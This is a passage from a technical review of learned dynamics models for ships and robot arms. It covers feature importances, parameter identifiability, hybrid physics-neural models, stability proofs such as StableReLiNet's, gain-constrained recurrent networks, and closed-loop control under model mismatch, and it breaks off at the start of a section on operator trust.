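| r′ = 0.7r − 0.2d | 0.7 and +0.1 | 0.4 and 0.4 |

When the correlation between the inputs is kept, all three equations get the same importances, because the calculation then uses only predictions for situations like those in the records. Varying the inputs independently gives the equations different importances, but it cannot show which equation is true of the ship. It is the better way to find out what the rudder does, provided there is other evidence that the model is right about the rudder.

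In *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning*, Murillo-González, Xu and Liu (2025) use importances to estimate causes directly. They train a network on a robot's data and calculate integrated gradients from a baseline of zero. The larger an input's score for some part of the next state, the higher the probability they assign to a causal link between the two. A second network then predicts the next state, with its inputs switched on and off at random according to these probabilities.

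They acknowledge that integrated gradients were not designed to test causality and that several causal structures can fit the same data, so they keep a probability for each link instead of choosing one structure. But the probabilities can also be wrong. In the autopilot example, the records cannot determine whether the first network learns the true equation or r′ = 0.8r. Their formula gives the rudder a probability of about 0.48 of being a cause if the network has learned the true equation, but 0.02, the lowest the method allows, if it has learned the other.

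Murillo-González and colleagues compared their estimates with the known links in a simulated cart that balances a pole. Most agreed, but the estimated probability that the pole's angular speed affects the cart's speed was too low. They suggest that the data contained weaker evidence for this link.

The causal model improved control. With noisy position estimates, a simulated wheeled vehicle using it completed one mission in 85.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 55.7 per cent for a much larger set of networks without causal links. This does not show that the links are right, because switching inputs off at random during training also keeps a network from depending too heavily on any one sensor, which would help with noise even if some links were wrong.

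### Coefficients that drift

Real records rarely contain a perfect correlation like the autopilot's, but a near-perfect one is enough to make the coefficients inaccurate while barely affecting the predictions. Naval engineers call this parameter drift.

The earlier example of a turning force of 3v + 4r shows how it works. Here v is the ship's sideways velocity and r its yaw rate. In turning circles and zigzags the two are strongly correlated, so suppose that v is always close to 2r:

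v = 2r + e

where e is a small departure from the usual pattern. If a developer fits a force of av + br, substituting for v gives

av + br = (2a + b)r + ae

The yaw rate varies a lot, so the developer can estimate the sum 2a + b accurately from the records, but can estimate a separately only from the effect of e. Suppose r has a standard deviation of 1, e has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the measured force has random errors with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 independent measurements, the standard error of 2a + b is 0.1, but that of a is 2. The developer would therefore estimate 2a + b as 10 ± 0.1, a as 3 ± 2 and b as 4 ± 4.

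For another zigzag, this uncertainty adds a typical error of about 0.14 to a typical force of 10, so the predictions are excellent. But when a tug pushes the ship sideways at v = 2 without turning it, the predicted force is 6 ± 4.

A linear regression reports these margins of error. A neural network trained on the same records has the same ambiguity, but its importances normally come without them. Training the network several times and comparing the importances would reveal this ambiguity only if the results differed. Many training methods penalise large coefficients, which favours the smallest pair that satisfies 2a + b = 10, namely a = 4 and b = 2. Every run could therefore give the same wrong answer.

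### Robot parameters that no movement reveals

For some parameters, even perfect data from every possible movement would not be enough. Consider a robot arm with one link that swings up and down. The torque its motor needs is

torque = (I + ml²) × acceleration + mgl × cos(angle)

where m is the link's mass, l is the distance from the joint to its centre of mass, I is its inertia about that centre, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The mass appears only in the combinations I + ml² and ml. A 10-kilogram link with l = 0.3 metres and I = 0.1 has the same value of both as a 15-kilogram link with l = 0.2 and I = 0.4: ml is 3 and I + ml² is 1. The two links need identical torques for every movement.

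This is harmless if the model only has to predict how the arm moves. But an engineer who relied on the fitted mass, perhaps to choose bolts for the base, could be wrong by half. A parameter is identifiable if the data can determine a single value for it. Here the two combinations are identifiable, but the mass is not.

Mower, Zong and Bou-Ammar (2025) write in *Data-driven Interpretable Hybrid Robot Dynamics* that the calculation that finds a robot's parameters is often ill-conditioned, meaning that small measurement errors can cause large errors in the result. They describe a method by Sousa and Cortesão that accepts only parameters a real object could have, which rules out values such as a negative mass. The method would accept both links in the example, since either could exist.

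### The timing of the robot's importances

The ReLiNet explanation of the KUKA arm, discussed earlier, shows signs of these problems. The first motor's torque in the last time step contributes 11.6 degrees to the first joint's final angle. With each step further back, the contribution changes sign and shrinks by a factor of about four.

This timing is not plausible. A torque has to accelerate the joint before the angle changes. Torque from half a second ago has had longer to act than torque from the last tenth of a second, so each newton-metre of it should have moved the joint at least as far. The torques themselves could account for the pattern only if they grew about a thousandfold in half a second and reversed at every step, which is very unlikely in smoothed records.

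The last contribution is also too large. The torque in that step alone would have to move the joint of a 1,120-kilogram arm an extra 11.6 degrees in a tenth of a second.

Correlation could explain both oddities. The torque usually changes little in a tenth of a second, so the records show the combined effect of torques at neighbouring steps much more clearly than the effect of each one. The first motor's contributions over the last six steps add up to about 9 degrees, and the model could have divided this total among them in many ways. The feedback controller may have added to the problem by making the torque a clue to where the joint already was. We can't tell from one printed prediction which explanation is right, but it is poor evidence that the importances describe the arm.

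### Richer test manoeuvres

The most direct remedy is to record movements that break the correlation. In the autopilot example, the crew could add small random rudder movements s to the autopilot's commands:

d = −0.5r + s

The ship then follows r′ = 0.8r + 0.2s. Since s does not depend on the yaw rate, the ship's response to s shows the rudder's effect. If gusts typically change the yaw rate by 0.1 per step and s has a standard deviation of 1 degree, 100 steps are enough to estimate that effect as 0.2 ± 0.01.

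Richer movements are also far more efficient than more data of the same kind. In the parameter drift example, the estimate of a was 3 ± 2. To reduce the margin to 0.1, the developer could record 400 times as many zigzags, or find manoeuvres in which the departures e are 20 times as large. For a ship, these could include berthing, reversing and sideways pushes from a tug or thruster. Robot engineers similarly use excitation trajectories, movements chosen to make the effects of different parameters easier to tell apart.

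Hatayama, Wakita and colleagues (2026), in *Proposing a hybrid ship maneuvering model through force/moment-level integration*, give some evidence that this helps. They recorded a three-metre model of the tanker Esso Osaka in a pond at the University of Osaka. One training set contained about two hours of berthing, turning and zigzag tests. A second set added 88 minutes of random manoeuvres, including some astern and some with the propeller reversed.

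The extra data nearly halved the model's yaw-rate error in a separate random manoeuvre, from 0.0063 to 0.0034 radians per second over 30-second forecasts. The error in a 35-degree turning test, a familiar manoeuvre, also fell by half. But the error in forward speed rose from 0.0239 to 0.0315 metres per second in the sharpest zigzag.

Part of the improvement may come from having more data, because the larger set was 73 per cent longer. A fairer comparison would have replaced some of the standard tests with random manoeuvres of the same length. The experiment also measured only forecast accuracy, so it does not show whether richer manoeuvres brought any coefficient closer to its true value.

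The manoeuvres that would reveal most about a machine may also be the ones its owner is least willing to try. Random rudder movements are easy to test on a scale model in a pond but unwelcome on a loaded tanker in a shipping lane. A factory robot's test movements are limited by the need to avoid its surroundings.

### Can built-in physics fix the meaning?

Developers who cannot get richer data can build physical knowledge into the model instead. If the model starts from equations whose terms have a physical meaning, its explanation might keep that meaning. How well this works depends on what the physical part contains and how far the learned part can override it.

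Baier, Boukhers and Staab built a hybrid ship model that adds the output of an LSTM to that of a simpler model. They first train the LSTM to correct the simpler model's error at a single step, using true states, and then train it on longer forecasts in which the hybrid runs on its own predictions. The table shows the average error in the ship's predicted position over 15 minutes.

| Model | Position error |
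|---|---|
| QLag (regression only) | 1,147 m |
| LSTM only | 290 m |
| Rigid-body equations + LSTM | 401 m |
| Rigid-body, propeller and rudder equations + LSTM | 317 m |
| Linear regression + LSTM | 273 m |
| Rigid-body equations + linear regression + LSTM | 269 m |

They consider the hybrid with an error of 273 metres the best overall. Its "physical" part is a linear regression that predicts the next state from the present state and the commands. The regression has no term for mass or damping, and its coefficients come from the same records as the network's. Adding rigid-body equations to it made no clear difference, since the confidence intervals overlap. When physical equations replaced the regression, the hybrid did worse than the LSTM alone. The 17-metre improvement over the LSTM is therefore not evidence that physics improved the model.

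Baier, Boukhers and Staab capped the network's correction to keep the hybrid interpretable. A cap of about 15 per cent of the simpler model's usual output range gave about the same accuracy as no cap. For a small quadcopter, a cap of about 8 per cent was enough. The LSTM alone was more accurate for the quadcopter, though, with a position error of 0.02 metres after one second, compared with 0.05 metres for the hybrids.

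A cap of 15 per cent sounds strict, but it applies to each step, and the model feeds every prediction into the next. Suppose the regression's yaw rate usually lies between −1 and 1 degree per second, a range of 2. The cap then gives the network a range of 0.3, so it can add up to 0.15 at every step. If the regression carries nine-tenths of the yaw rate over to the next step, a constant correction builds up to

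0.15 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 1.5 degrees per second

The network could therefore stay within its cap and still change a forecast from a straight course to a turn that completes a full circle every four minutes.

The cap is also loose for a single step. The yaw rate usually changes little in one second, so the regression gets most of its prediction by copying the present value. A cap of 15 per cent of the full range may be larger than the whole change. The regression's coefficients could then describe a part of the model that has little influence on how the ship turns. Baier, Boukhers and Staab acknowledge that licensing would also require research into what the network has learned.

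### Corrections to forces

The Osaka hybrid keeps more of the physics. Its physical part calculates the forces from the hull, propeller, rudder and wind separately, and the network adds a correction to the total force. The equations of motion then convert the corrected force into movement, so an engineer can compare the correction with the physical forces.

During training, Hatayama and colleagues penalise corrections larger than 20 per cent of the physical force. They chose this figure because earlier studies had found errors of about 2 to 6 per cent in steady turns and about 20 per cent in zigzags. If the ship's state looks unlike the training data, the model switches the correction off.

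For 30-second forecasts, the hybrid's errors averaged 30 to 50 per cent lower than those of the physical model alone. The switch also seems to have helped. In a random manoeuvre, a type left out of the training data, the error in forward speed was 0.0340 metres per second for a pure neural network, 0.0210 for the physical model and 0.0199 for the hybrid.

The forces are harder to interpret. In the forward direction, the correction sometimes "notably exceeds" the physical force, despite the penalty. This may be partly because the physical force is a small difference between large forces. Suppose the propeller pushes with 10 newtons and the hull's drag is 9.5, leaving 0.5. Fixing a 5 per cent error in the drag would take a correction of almost 0.5 newtons, about the size of the physical force, but the penalty begins at 0.1.

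During turns, the correction also opposes the hull force. Hatayama and colleagues think the network has learned effects of sharp turns that the physical model misses. But an error in the propeller formula could require the same correction, because both forces act along the ship. The study cannot distinguish between the two explanations because it compares the model with measured motion, not measured forces. A captive test could distinguish between them because it measures forces directly.

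The network's inputs include the ship's compass heading as well as the relative wind. In calm water, the forces on a ship do not depend on whether it points north or east. If the correction changes with the heading, it probably describes waves or currents in the pond, or a fault in the measurements, and would not apply elsewhere.

### When the physics is wrong

Nobody knows the exact forces on the model ship in the Osaka study. In *Domain-aware Control-oriented Neural Models for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, Shaw Cortez, Vasisht and colleagues (2022) instead simulated a torpedo-shaped underwater vehicle with known equations, so they could add a chosen amount of error to the physical part of a hybrid model and see how well a neural network compensated.

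| Model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Correct equations, coefficients fitted to the data | 0.025 |
| Hybrid, fixed coefficients up to 30% wrong | 2.6 |
| Hybrid, fixed coefficients up to 50% wrong | 6.0 |
| Hybrid, fixed coefficients up to 100% wrong | 82.7 |
| Neural network with physical constraints | 8.0 |
| Neural network alone | 16.5 |

With badly wrong coefficients, the hybrid did much worse than a neural network without any equations. Shaw Cortez and colleagues suggest that the wrong physics may have been close to unstable, so the network had to correct two problems at once. Built-in physics therefore helps if it is roughly right, but can otherwise make the model worse.

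The correct equations with fitted coefficients did best by far, as expected, since the same equations generated the data. Shaw Cortez and colleagues started these coefficients up to 100 per cent away from their true values to test whether training would recover them. However, they report only the prediction errors, which can be small even when the coefficients are wrong.

One of their equations, for the vehicle's pitching motion, shows why. It contains the damping terms M₁uq and M₂q, where u is forward speed and q is pitch rate. At a constant speed of 2, the damping depends only on the sum 2M₁ + M₂. The pairs (−1, −3) and (−2, −1) both give −5, so they predict the same motion at that speed but different motions at any other. The training manoeuvres varied the thrust, which should help to separate the terms, but a table of the fitted coefficients next to the true ones would have shown directly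 whether it did.

### Checking what a model recovers

*Interpretable Data-Driven Ship Dynamics Model* publishes its model's eleven fitted parameters: one for the propeller's sideways force, three for the hull's resistance, and seven for the rudder's lift and drag. The developers fitted them to simulated voyages of two container ships, about 85 and 130 metres long.

The fitted curves differ significantly from the baseline curves, which came from captive tests. The paper still concludes that the models obey the underlying physics, because the lift curve is S-shaped and the drag curve is a parabola. This is weak evidence, because the model describes drag with a quadratic formula, which always gives a parabola. For lift, the fitting procedure already required the right sign and a limited size, which leaves few shapes other than an S. Comparing the fitted curves with the simulators' own rudder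 and resistance forces would be a much harder test.

The fitted curves could also be compensating for errors elsewhere in the model. The paper assumes the hull's hydrodynamic coefficients are accurate and leaves them fixed. In a steady turn, the rudder's force balances the water's damping. If the assumed damping were 20 per cent too low, the fit could make the rudder 20 per cent too weak and still predict the turn correctly. The error would show when the rudder returned to the middle and the damping alone slowed the ship's turn. Voyages with many rudder changes limit this compensation but may not rule it out.

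Symbolic regression searches for a formula as well as fitting its coefficients. A program combines the inputs using operations such as addition and multiplication, and selects for formulas that are accurate and short. Mower and colleagues used it to predict the motor torques of two robot arms from their recorded movements.

The Franka arm in their study was simulated, so they knew the true damping coefficients of its seven joints, which ranged from 2.25 to 6.75. Symbolic regression recovered every one to within 1 per cent. For the sixth joint, it found 2.99 when the true value was 3. The resulting formulas had relative errors of at most 0.004 on new movements, compared with 0.24 to 1.36 for neural networks.

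This does check the recovered terms against known physics, but the check was easy. The data had no sensor noise, and the inputs already included the torques due to inertia, gravity and the interaction between moving joints, calculated from the simulator's own equations. The program only had to add these torques and find one more term, proportional to each joint's speed.

The other arm was a real WAM, a cable-driven arm with seven joints. Mower and colleagues used three one-minute recordings for training and one for testing. Symbolic regression had relative errors between 0.18 and 0.55 on the test recording, lower than those of the neural networks. SINDy, which also produces explicit equations by selecting terms from a fixed list, had the lowest training errors, at most 0.18, but its test errors ranged from 4 to 60. A readable equation may therefore describe little more than the recordings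 used to fit it.

Some of the WAM formulas look like familiar physics, such as friction that grows with speed. Others fail a simple check. The formula for the first joint is

torque = acceleration + speed × (4.72 − speed²)

At a constant speed the acceleration is zero, and the remaining torque should be what the motor needs to overcome friction. In the formula, that torque becomes negative above about 2.2 radians per second, which means the motor would have to hold the joint back, as if friction were pushing it along. Real friction opposes motion at every speed, so the formula must be wrong above that speed, even if it fits the recorded speeds well.

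Mower and colleagues also tried a hybrid in which symbolic regression only corrects a standard rigid-body model. For three of the seven joints, the correction subtracts the rigid-body model's entire gravity torque. For the third joint, it replaces that torque with a multiple of the product of two joint angles. The combined model therefore has no gravity term for these joints, although an engineer reading the rigid-body part would think it did.

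Mower and colleagues note that their formulas partly undo the gravity torque, and say that some of the more complicated terms may be "identification artifacts". They present the terms as hypotheses for mechanical analysis, and four recordings can support little more than that. The gravity question would be easy to investigate by holding the arm still in several positions, where the motor torque depends only on gravity and static friction.

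A similar check is possible for ReLiNet's ship importances, because the ship data come from a simulator. The developers could rerun the simulator with the same wind and waves, add one degree of rudder for one second, and compare the change in the ship's motion with the corresponding importance. Repeating this for different speeds and sea states would show how often the importances match the size and direction of the rudder's effect, at least for the simulated ship.

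## Does a proof of stability make a model safe to use?

Experiments can test a model against its plant in only some of the situations in which the machine will operate. A mathematical proof can cover all of them, so some developers offer a proof of stability as evidence of safety. StableReLiNet comes with such a proof, which needs only a small repair to be correct. But the proof is about the model's equations, and an assessor has to know what it leaves out.

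### Why developers want a stable model

Suppose a ship's yaw rate falls by 2 per cent each second when the rudder is in the middle, so it is multiplied by 0.98 every second. A model that multiplies it by 1.02 instead is about 4 per cent wrong after one second. After 60 seconds, the real yaw rate has fallen to 30 per cent of its original value, but the model predicts that it has more than tripled. After ten minutes, the model predicts a yaw rate about 145,000 times the original.

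Mamakoukas, Xherija and Murphey (2020), in *Memory-Efficient Learning of Stable Linear Dynamical Systems for Prediction and Control*, warn that a fitted model can be unstable even if the real system is stable. They tested learned models on a Franka robot arm and report that those learned without a stability constraint can cause unsafe movements.

Baier and colleagues describe stability as a "surrogate" for formal safety guarantees. They expect a stable model's outputs to stay bounded, to settle when the inputs are constant, and to depend less and less on old inputs. A false sensor reading would then do limited damage to later predictions.

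### How StableReLiNet guarantees decay

At each step, ReLiNet multiplies its state by a matrix A_t, which its recurrent network outputs without constraint. Even if each matrix were stable on its own, the state could still grow without bound. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) and the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0) each turn any state into zero when applied twice. But if the network alternates between them, starting with the second, the state (1, 0) becomes (0, 2), then (4, 0), and keeps quadrupling every two steps.

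StableReLiNet prevents this by giving all its matrices a common structure:

A_t = T⁻¹ D_t T, with D_t = diag(tanh(W h_t))

T is a learned matrix that stays the same at every step. D_t is a diagonal matrix. The hidden state h_t determines its diagonal entries, and the tanh function keeps them between −1 and 1.

The aim is exponential stability, which means that with all inputs at zero,

‖x_t‖ ≤ c · λᵗ · ‖x₀‖

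for some constant c and some λ below 1. The proof takes a few lines. Let z_t = T x_t. With no input, x_t = T⁻¹ D_t T x_(t−1), so

z_t = D_t z_(t−1)

Each step therefore multiplies every entry of z by its own factor between −1 and 1. If every factor has absolute value at most λ, then ‖z_t‖ ≤ λᵗ ‖z₀‖. Converting z back to x gives the bound above, with c = ‖T⁻¹‖ · ‖T‖.

Baier and colleagues rely on a theorem about a finite list of matrices, so λ can be the largest factor on the list. But their network can produce infinitely many matrices, and if the factors approach 1, the state may never shrink to zero. For example, multiplying by 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on never takes a number below half its original size. Every entry of an LSTM's hidden state lies between −1 and 1, so if s is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of W, no factor can exceed tanh(s). Setting λ = tanh(s) therefore repairs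 the proof.

This λ may be too close to 1 to be useful. If s is 2, λ is 0.964 and λᵗ falls to 0.11 after 60 steps. If s is 5, λ is 0.99991 and λᵗ falls by only about half a per cent in as many steps. An assessor therefore needs the values of c and λ as well as the theorem.

### A false reading that the model never forgets

The definition of exponential stability sets all inputs to zero, but a ship under way has its propeller turning and its rudder moving. Baier and colleagues state that exponential stability also makes the effects of any input decay. This is true of a command's direct effect on the state. But commands also act through the hidden state, and the proof does not show that the effects of past commands on the hidden state decay.

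A latch, which is a memory with two resting values, shows what can go wrong. Consider this model of a ship's yaw rate r:

h_t = tanh(2h_(t−1) + s_t)

r_t = 0.9 r_(t−1) + 0.01 h_t d_t

Here d is the rudder angle, and s is a scaled wind reading that is normally close to zero. A second, constant hidden number can supply the 0.9. When s is zero, h rests at either 0.96 or −0.96. When the rudder angle is zero, the yaw rate falls by a tenth at every step regardless of h, so the model is exponentially stable.

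Suppose h is 0.96 and the rudder stays at 10 degrees, so the predicted yaw rate settles at 0.96 degrees per second. Then the wind sensor gives a single false reading of −4. h drops to −0.97 and stays near −0.96 after the readings return to normal. With the rudder still at 10 degrees, the predicted ship now turns the other way, and its yaw rate settles at −0.96 degrees per second for the rest of the forecast.

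A recurrent network can also keep cycling when its inputs are constant, so its outputs may never settle. The proof guarantees only the first of the three properties that Baier and colleagues expect, which is that bounded inputs give bounded outputs. This holds because the hidden state also limits the size of B_t, the matrix that multiplies the commands.

Model-predictive control would limit the damage from a latch, because the model recalculates its hidden state from the last 60 measurements before each new forecast. On the ship, a false reading therefore drops out after a minute. A simulation that runs for hours without restarting lacks this protection. To look for latches in a trained model, a developer can run it twice with the same inputs, except for one false reading in the second run, and check whether the two forecasts converge.

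Developers can also rule out latches in advance. *Deep Long-Short Term Memory networks* (2023) derives conditions on an LSTM's weights that guarantee incremental input-to-state stability. This property limits the distance between two runs of a model by the differences in their disturbances and starting states, and the influence of the starting states fades with time (*Deep networks for system identification*, 2023). Developers can enforce the LSTM conditions during training, and the LSTM paper used this method to model a brake-by-wire system from experimental data.

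In the latch, changing 2h to 0.5h would be enough, because the gap between two values of h would then at least halve at every step once the inputs agree again. If StableReLiNet's recurrent network met a condition of this kind, the false reading's effect on its matrices would also fade, and the decay bound would then ensure that any remaining effect on the state faded too. However, the network might lose some accuracy because it would be less able to retain useful information, such as the pattern of the waves.

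### Rolling ships and resting joints

StableReLiNet's structure also excludes some motions of real machines. The diagonal entries of D_t are real numbers, and they are the eigenvalues of A_t, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks particular patterns in the state. So if the matrices stay fixed, each pattern either dies away smoothly or changes sign at every step.

A ship that heels over and swings back does neither. If it rolls with a period of ten seconds and loses 5 per cent of its swing each second, its roll angle follows

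roll_t = 1.54 roll_(t−1) − 0.90 roll_(t−2)

The eigenvalues of this equation are complex (0.77 ± 0.56i), and a real diagonal matrix cannot have complex eigenvalues. StableReLiNet can still imitate rolling by changing its matrices every second, and it was only slightly less accurate than ReLiNet on the ship data. But the oscillation then has to come from the hidden state, and the explanation could attribute the roll to the wind or the rudder when the real cause was the ship's starting angle.

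A simple remedy would be to replace pairs of diagonal entries with two-by-two blocks that rotate part of the state and shrink it by a factor below λ. These blocks have complex eigenvalues, and the same short proof of exponential stability would still hold because they never lengthen z by more than the proof allows.

The robot arm is a harder case because a joint that turns about a vertical axis has no tendency to return to zero. Without torque, friction stops it and it stays there, so the correct factor for its angle is exactly 1, which tanh never reaches. If the joint rests at 40 degrees, a model with a factor of 0.99 predicts 22 degrees six seconds later. Training can push the factor up to 0.9999, which gives 39.8 degrees, but the guaranteed decay is then almost nothing. In this case the proof guarantees that the model has a property the arm does not have. The ship data mostly avoid the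 problem because they leave out the heading and contain velocities and a roll angle, which die away in calm water.

### A limit on how much the forecast can change

Frank, Aspandi and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Recurrent Neural Network to Identify Ship Motion in Open Water*, proved a different property, one that rules out latches. They used the same simulated patrol ship and trained recurrent networks with a limit γ on the incremental gain. For any two input sequences a and b that start from the same state, the outputs must satisfy

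Σ ‖ŷ_a − ŷ_b‖² ≤ γ² · Σ ‖u_a − u_b‖²

where both sums run over all time steps. For the equation r′ = 0.9r + 0.2d, the smallest possible γ is 2, because one extra degree of rudder, held for a long time, adds 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 to the yaw rate. The latch has no finite γ. One false reading adds to the right-hand side once, but the left-hand side keeps growing. A heading or a joint angle that adds up all past commands has no finite γ either.

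To enforce the limit, Frank and colleagues write the network as a linear system whose signals pass through tanh functions and back in. The slope of tanh is always between 0 and 1, so when its input changes, its output changes in the same direction and by no more. Using only this fact, they look for a positive definite matrix X that measures the difference Δx between the states of two runs by V = Δxᵀ X Δx, such that at every step

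V(next) − V(now) ≤ γ² ‖Δu‖² − ‖Δŷ‖²

When we add up this inequality over all steps, every V cancels except the first and the last. The first is zero because both runs start from the same state, and the last cannot be negative, so the sum gives the limit on the gain.

The step-by-step condition holds for all states and inputs if a matrix M, built from the network's weights, X and γ, has only negative eigenvalues. This type of requirement is called a linear matrix inequality. During training, a penalty rises steeply as any eigenvalue of M approaches zero. If an update would make an eigenvalue zero or positive, the program tries smaller updates, and it stops training if 100 attempts fail.

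The limit does not cover measurements taken before the forecast. A separate LSTM, which has no such constraint, uses 50 seconds of these measurements to set the starting state. A false reading among them can therefore shift the early forecast by more than γ implies.

The constrained networks were less accurate than the unconstrained ones. On validation data, the best constrained network had an average error of 0.092, compared with 0.032 for the best LSTM and 0.045 and 0.047 for the best networks of two simpler unconstrained designs. In 15-minute forecasts of routine manoeuvres, constrained networks had errors of 0.091 and 0.093, about twice the 0.048 of an unconstrained one.

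On the out-of-distribution data, the scores look almost equal, at 0.199 for a constrained network and 0.206 for an unconstrained one. But this average adds errors in metres per second to errors in radians, so the two speeds dominate it. The separate errors of the same two networks, with angles converted to degrees, look quite different:

| Out-of-distribution error | Constrained | Unconstrained |
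|---|---|---|
| Forward speed (m/s) | 0.535 | 0.737 |
| Sideways speed (m/s) | 0.403 | 0.261 |
| Roll rate (degrees/s) | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Yaw rate (degrees/s) | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Roll angle (degrees) | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The constrained network was better only at predicting forward speed. Its yaw-rate error was more than twice as large, which matters a great deal when forecasting the ship's course. Frank and colleagues conclude that constrained networks generalise slightly better because their average error rises less from routine to unfamiliar data, but part of the reason is that their error was already higher on routine data.

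Some of the lost accuracy may come from the training method. Raising γ only adds to the networks allowed, so the best achievable training error cannot get worse. Yet the best validation error was higher with γ² = 40 (0.106) than with γ² = 20 (0.092). Frank and colleagues suspect that training got stuck near the edge of the permitted range. Their best constrained network stopped after 427 rounds, which took more than three hours, while the best LSTM completed 2,000 rounds in 28 minutes.

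Frank and colleagues also searched for the inputs that would change each network's forecast most. Starting from a recorded sequence, a program adjusted a disturbance over 1,000 steps to raise the ratio of output change to input change. The highest ratio it found is a lower limit on the true gain, because the search may have missed the worst case. The proof gives an upper limit, which can be too high by at most the gap between the two.

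For the unconstrained networks, the search found gains above the limits guaranteed for the constrained ones. Frank and colleagues link the inputs that produce such high gains to dangerous predictions, such as a roll angle that suddenly swings up. For the constrained networks, the gains it found were well below the guaranteed limits. The constraints are probably stricter than they need to be, since the proof covers every combination of tanh slopes between 0 and 1, including some that the network may never produce.

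In *Robust recurrent neural network for system identification with prior knowledge*, Frank proposes giving the model a known linear approximation of the ship, so that the network has to learn only the remaining error. Frank hypothesizes that this would recover accuracy.

*Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) describes recurrent equilibrium networks, which can convert freely chosen parameters into weights that always meet the stability conditions, so that ordinary training cannot produce an unstable model. Similarly, no choice of W can push StableReLiNet's tanh factors beyond 1. Recurrent equilibrium networks have to solve an equation for their internal values at every time step. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) removed that equation, which made training and prediction up to ten times faster with similar performance.

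*Physics-informed structured learning of a class of recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses matrix inequalities to impose incremental stability on the model where the plant itself has this property. This makes sense for a safety argument because the developer has to justify the property for the real machine before building it into the model.

### Stable model, stable plant, stable control

A proof that the model is stable does not show that the plant is stable, either on its own or with its controller running. Engineers call the plant and controller together the closed loop.

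Some broad-hulled tankers are unstable on a straight course. With the rudder in the middle, they drift into a turn and stay in it. An exponentially stable model of such a ship would wrongly predict that the turn dies out. A good autopilot can still keep the tanker straight, so the ship and autopilot together can be stable even though the ship alone is not.

A stable model of a stable plant can also lead to an unstable closed loop. Suppose the real ship follows r′ = 0.9r + 0.2d, but the model is r′ = 0.9r + 0.05d. Both are stable, but the model underestimates the rudder's effect by a factor of four. The table shows two autopilot rules that an engineer might design with this model.

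| Autopilot rule | Next yaw rate, model | Next yaw rate, ship |
|---|---|---|
| d = −18r | 0 | −2.7r |
| d = −9r | 0.45r | −0.9r |

In the model, the first rule stops any turn in one step. On the ship, each step reverses the turn and makes it 2.7 times as fast, until the rudder reaches its limit. The second rule uses half as much rudder and stabilises the ship, though slowly. A more cautious controller can therefore tolerate a larger error in the model.

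Even a stable closed loop can be unsafe. Under the second rule, the ship swings from side to side, and each swing is only a tenth smaller than the last. In a narrow channel, it could hit the bank before it settled. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists stability and constraint satisfaction as separate properties, and a controller may need a proof of each.

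### Bounding the gap between model and plant

Any proof about the closed loop needs a bound on the difference between the model and the plant. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (2021) warns that assuming no difference is unacceptable in most cases. It also shows that if the plant and the model are both stable, meaning that bounded inputs produce bounded outputs, the difference between their outputs is bounded too. The controller can then treat the difference as an unknown disturbance and keep the model's predicted outputs at least the bound away from every limit. This works only if the bound is small enough. If the bound is 10 metres and the channel leaves 8 metres to spare, the controller will find no acceptable plan.

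The 2021 paper named closed-loop stability with an imperfect model as a subject for further research. Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch*, now give conditions for it under model-predictive control. They measure the mismatch as the largest value of

|f(x, u) − g(x, u)| / (|x| + |u|)

where f is the model, g is the plant, x is the state's distance from its target, and u is the command. The maximum covers every state in a chosen region and every permitted command. In the rudder example, the model and the ship differ by 0.15d, so the mismatch is 0.15.

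If the mismatch is small enough, the real plant approaches its target exponentially. Earlier bounds on the permitted mismatch generally became stricter as the horizon grew, but these hold for any horizon because the stability of the closed loop counteracts the build-up of errors. The theory also requires that the controller can bring the model to its target at a limited cost, and that the model is exact at the target. A ship model that omits a steady current would violate the last condition. Moldenhauer and colleagues note that the plant can then still be guaranteed to settle close to the target, but not exactly on it.

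The mismatch bound has to hold everywhere in the region, so neither an average test error nor a conformal bound is enough to establish it. For some learned models, the mismatch can provably be made as small as desired if the plant is smooth enough and the data cover the whole region.

Some controllers run a copy of the model beside the plant and respond to the difference between them. *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (2024) shows that lowering the controller's gain can keep the closed loop stable despite a mismatch between the model and the plant. *Boosting the transient performance of reference tracking controllers with neural networks* (2025) extends the idea to reaching a set target, if the mismatch has a finite incremental gain.

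In the rudder example, one extra degree of rudder, held for a long time, adds 2 to the ship's yaw rate but only 0.5 to the model's, so the mismatch has a gain of 1.5. If the controller responds to each unit of mismatch with less than 1/1.5 = 0.67 degrees of rudder, the signal shrinks each time it goes round the loop, and the ship remains stable. Frank and colleagues prove a limit on the gain of the model alone, which cannot replace the mismatch gain in this calculation. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) uses recurrent equilibrium networks for flight control partly because they make such gains easy to limit.

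Large plants often have several controllers that disturb one another. *Decentralised model predictive control of recurrent neural network models* (2026) treats the influence of neighbouring controllers as a bounded disturbance. It shows that the state of each part stays within a fixed distance of its plan and proves that the whole system settles at its target.

*Combined Learning of Linear Parameter-Varying Models and Robust Control Invariant Sets* (Mulagaleti and Bemporad, 2024) addresses the limits a machine must not cross. Its model is linear parameter-varying, like ReLiNet, but each of its matrices is a weighted average of a few fixed matrices, so a controller's designer knows the range of possible matrices in advance.

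While fitting the model, Mulagaleti and Bemporad's program searches for a region of states within which the controller can always keep the system. From anywhere in the region, some permitted command must keep the outputs within their limits, whichever matrices apply and whatever the model error, provided the error stays within an assumed range. The program favours models with a large region of this kind and rejects any model without one, however well it predicts. They demonstrated the resulting controller on a simulated mass, spring and damper.

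The range of errors is estimated from the data and then widened by a factor that the user chooses, because a finite record may not contain the largest error. The safety guarantee depends on that choice. A robot arm carrying an unusually heavy load could produce errors outside the range even if the proof is correct, so the machine would still need a way to detect large errors and a safe fallback.

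## Do explanations help operators and assessors judge better?

When a model's errors exceed the range its designers assumed, the last safeguard is often a person who notices the problem and takes over. Developers hope that explanations will help this person and the assessor who examines the system before use. The most relevant experiments concern systems that advise navigators on how to avoid other ships. None used a learned dynamics model, and only one showed people importance scores.

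### Trust and reliance

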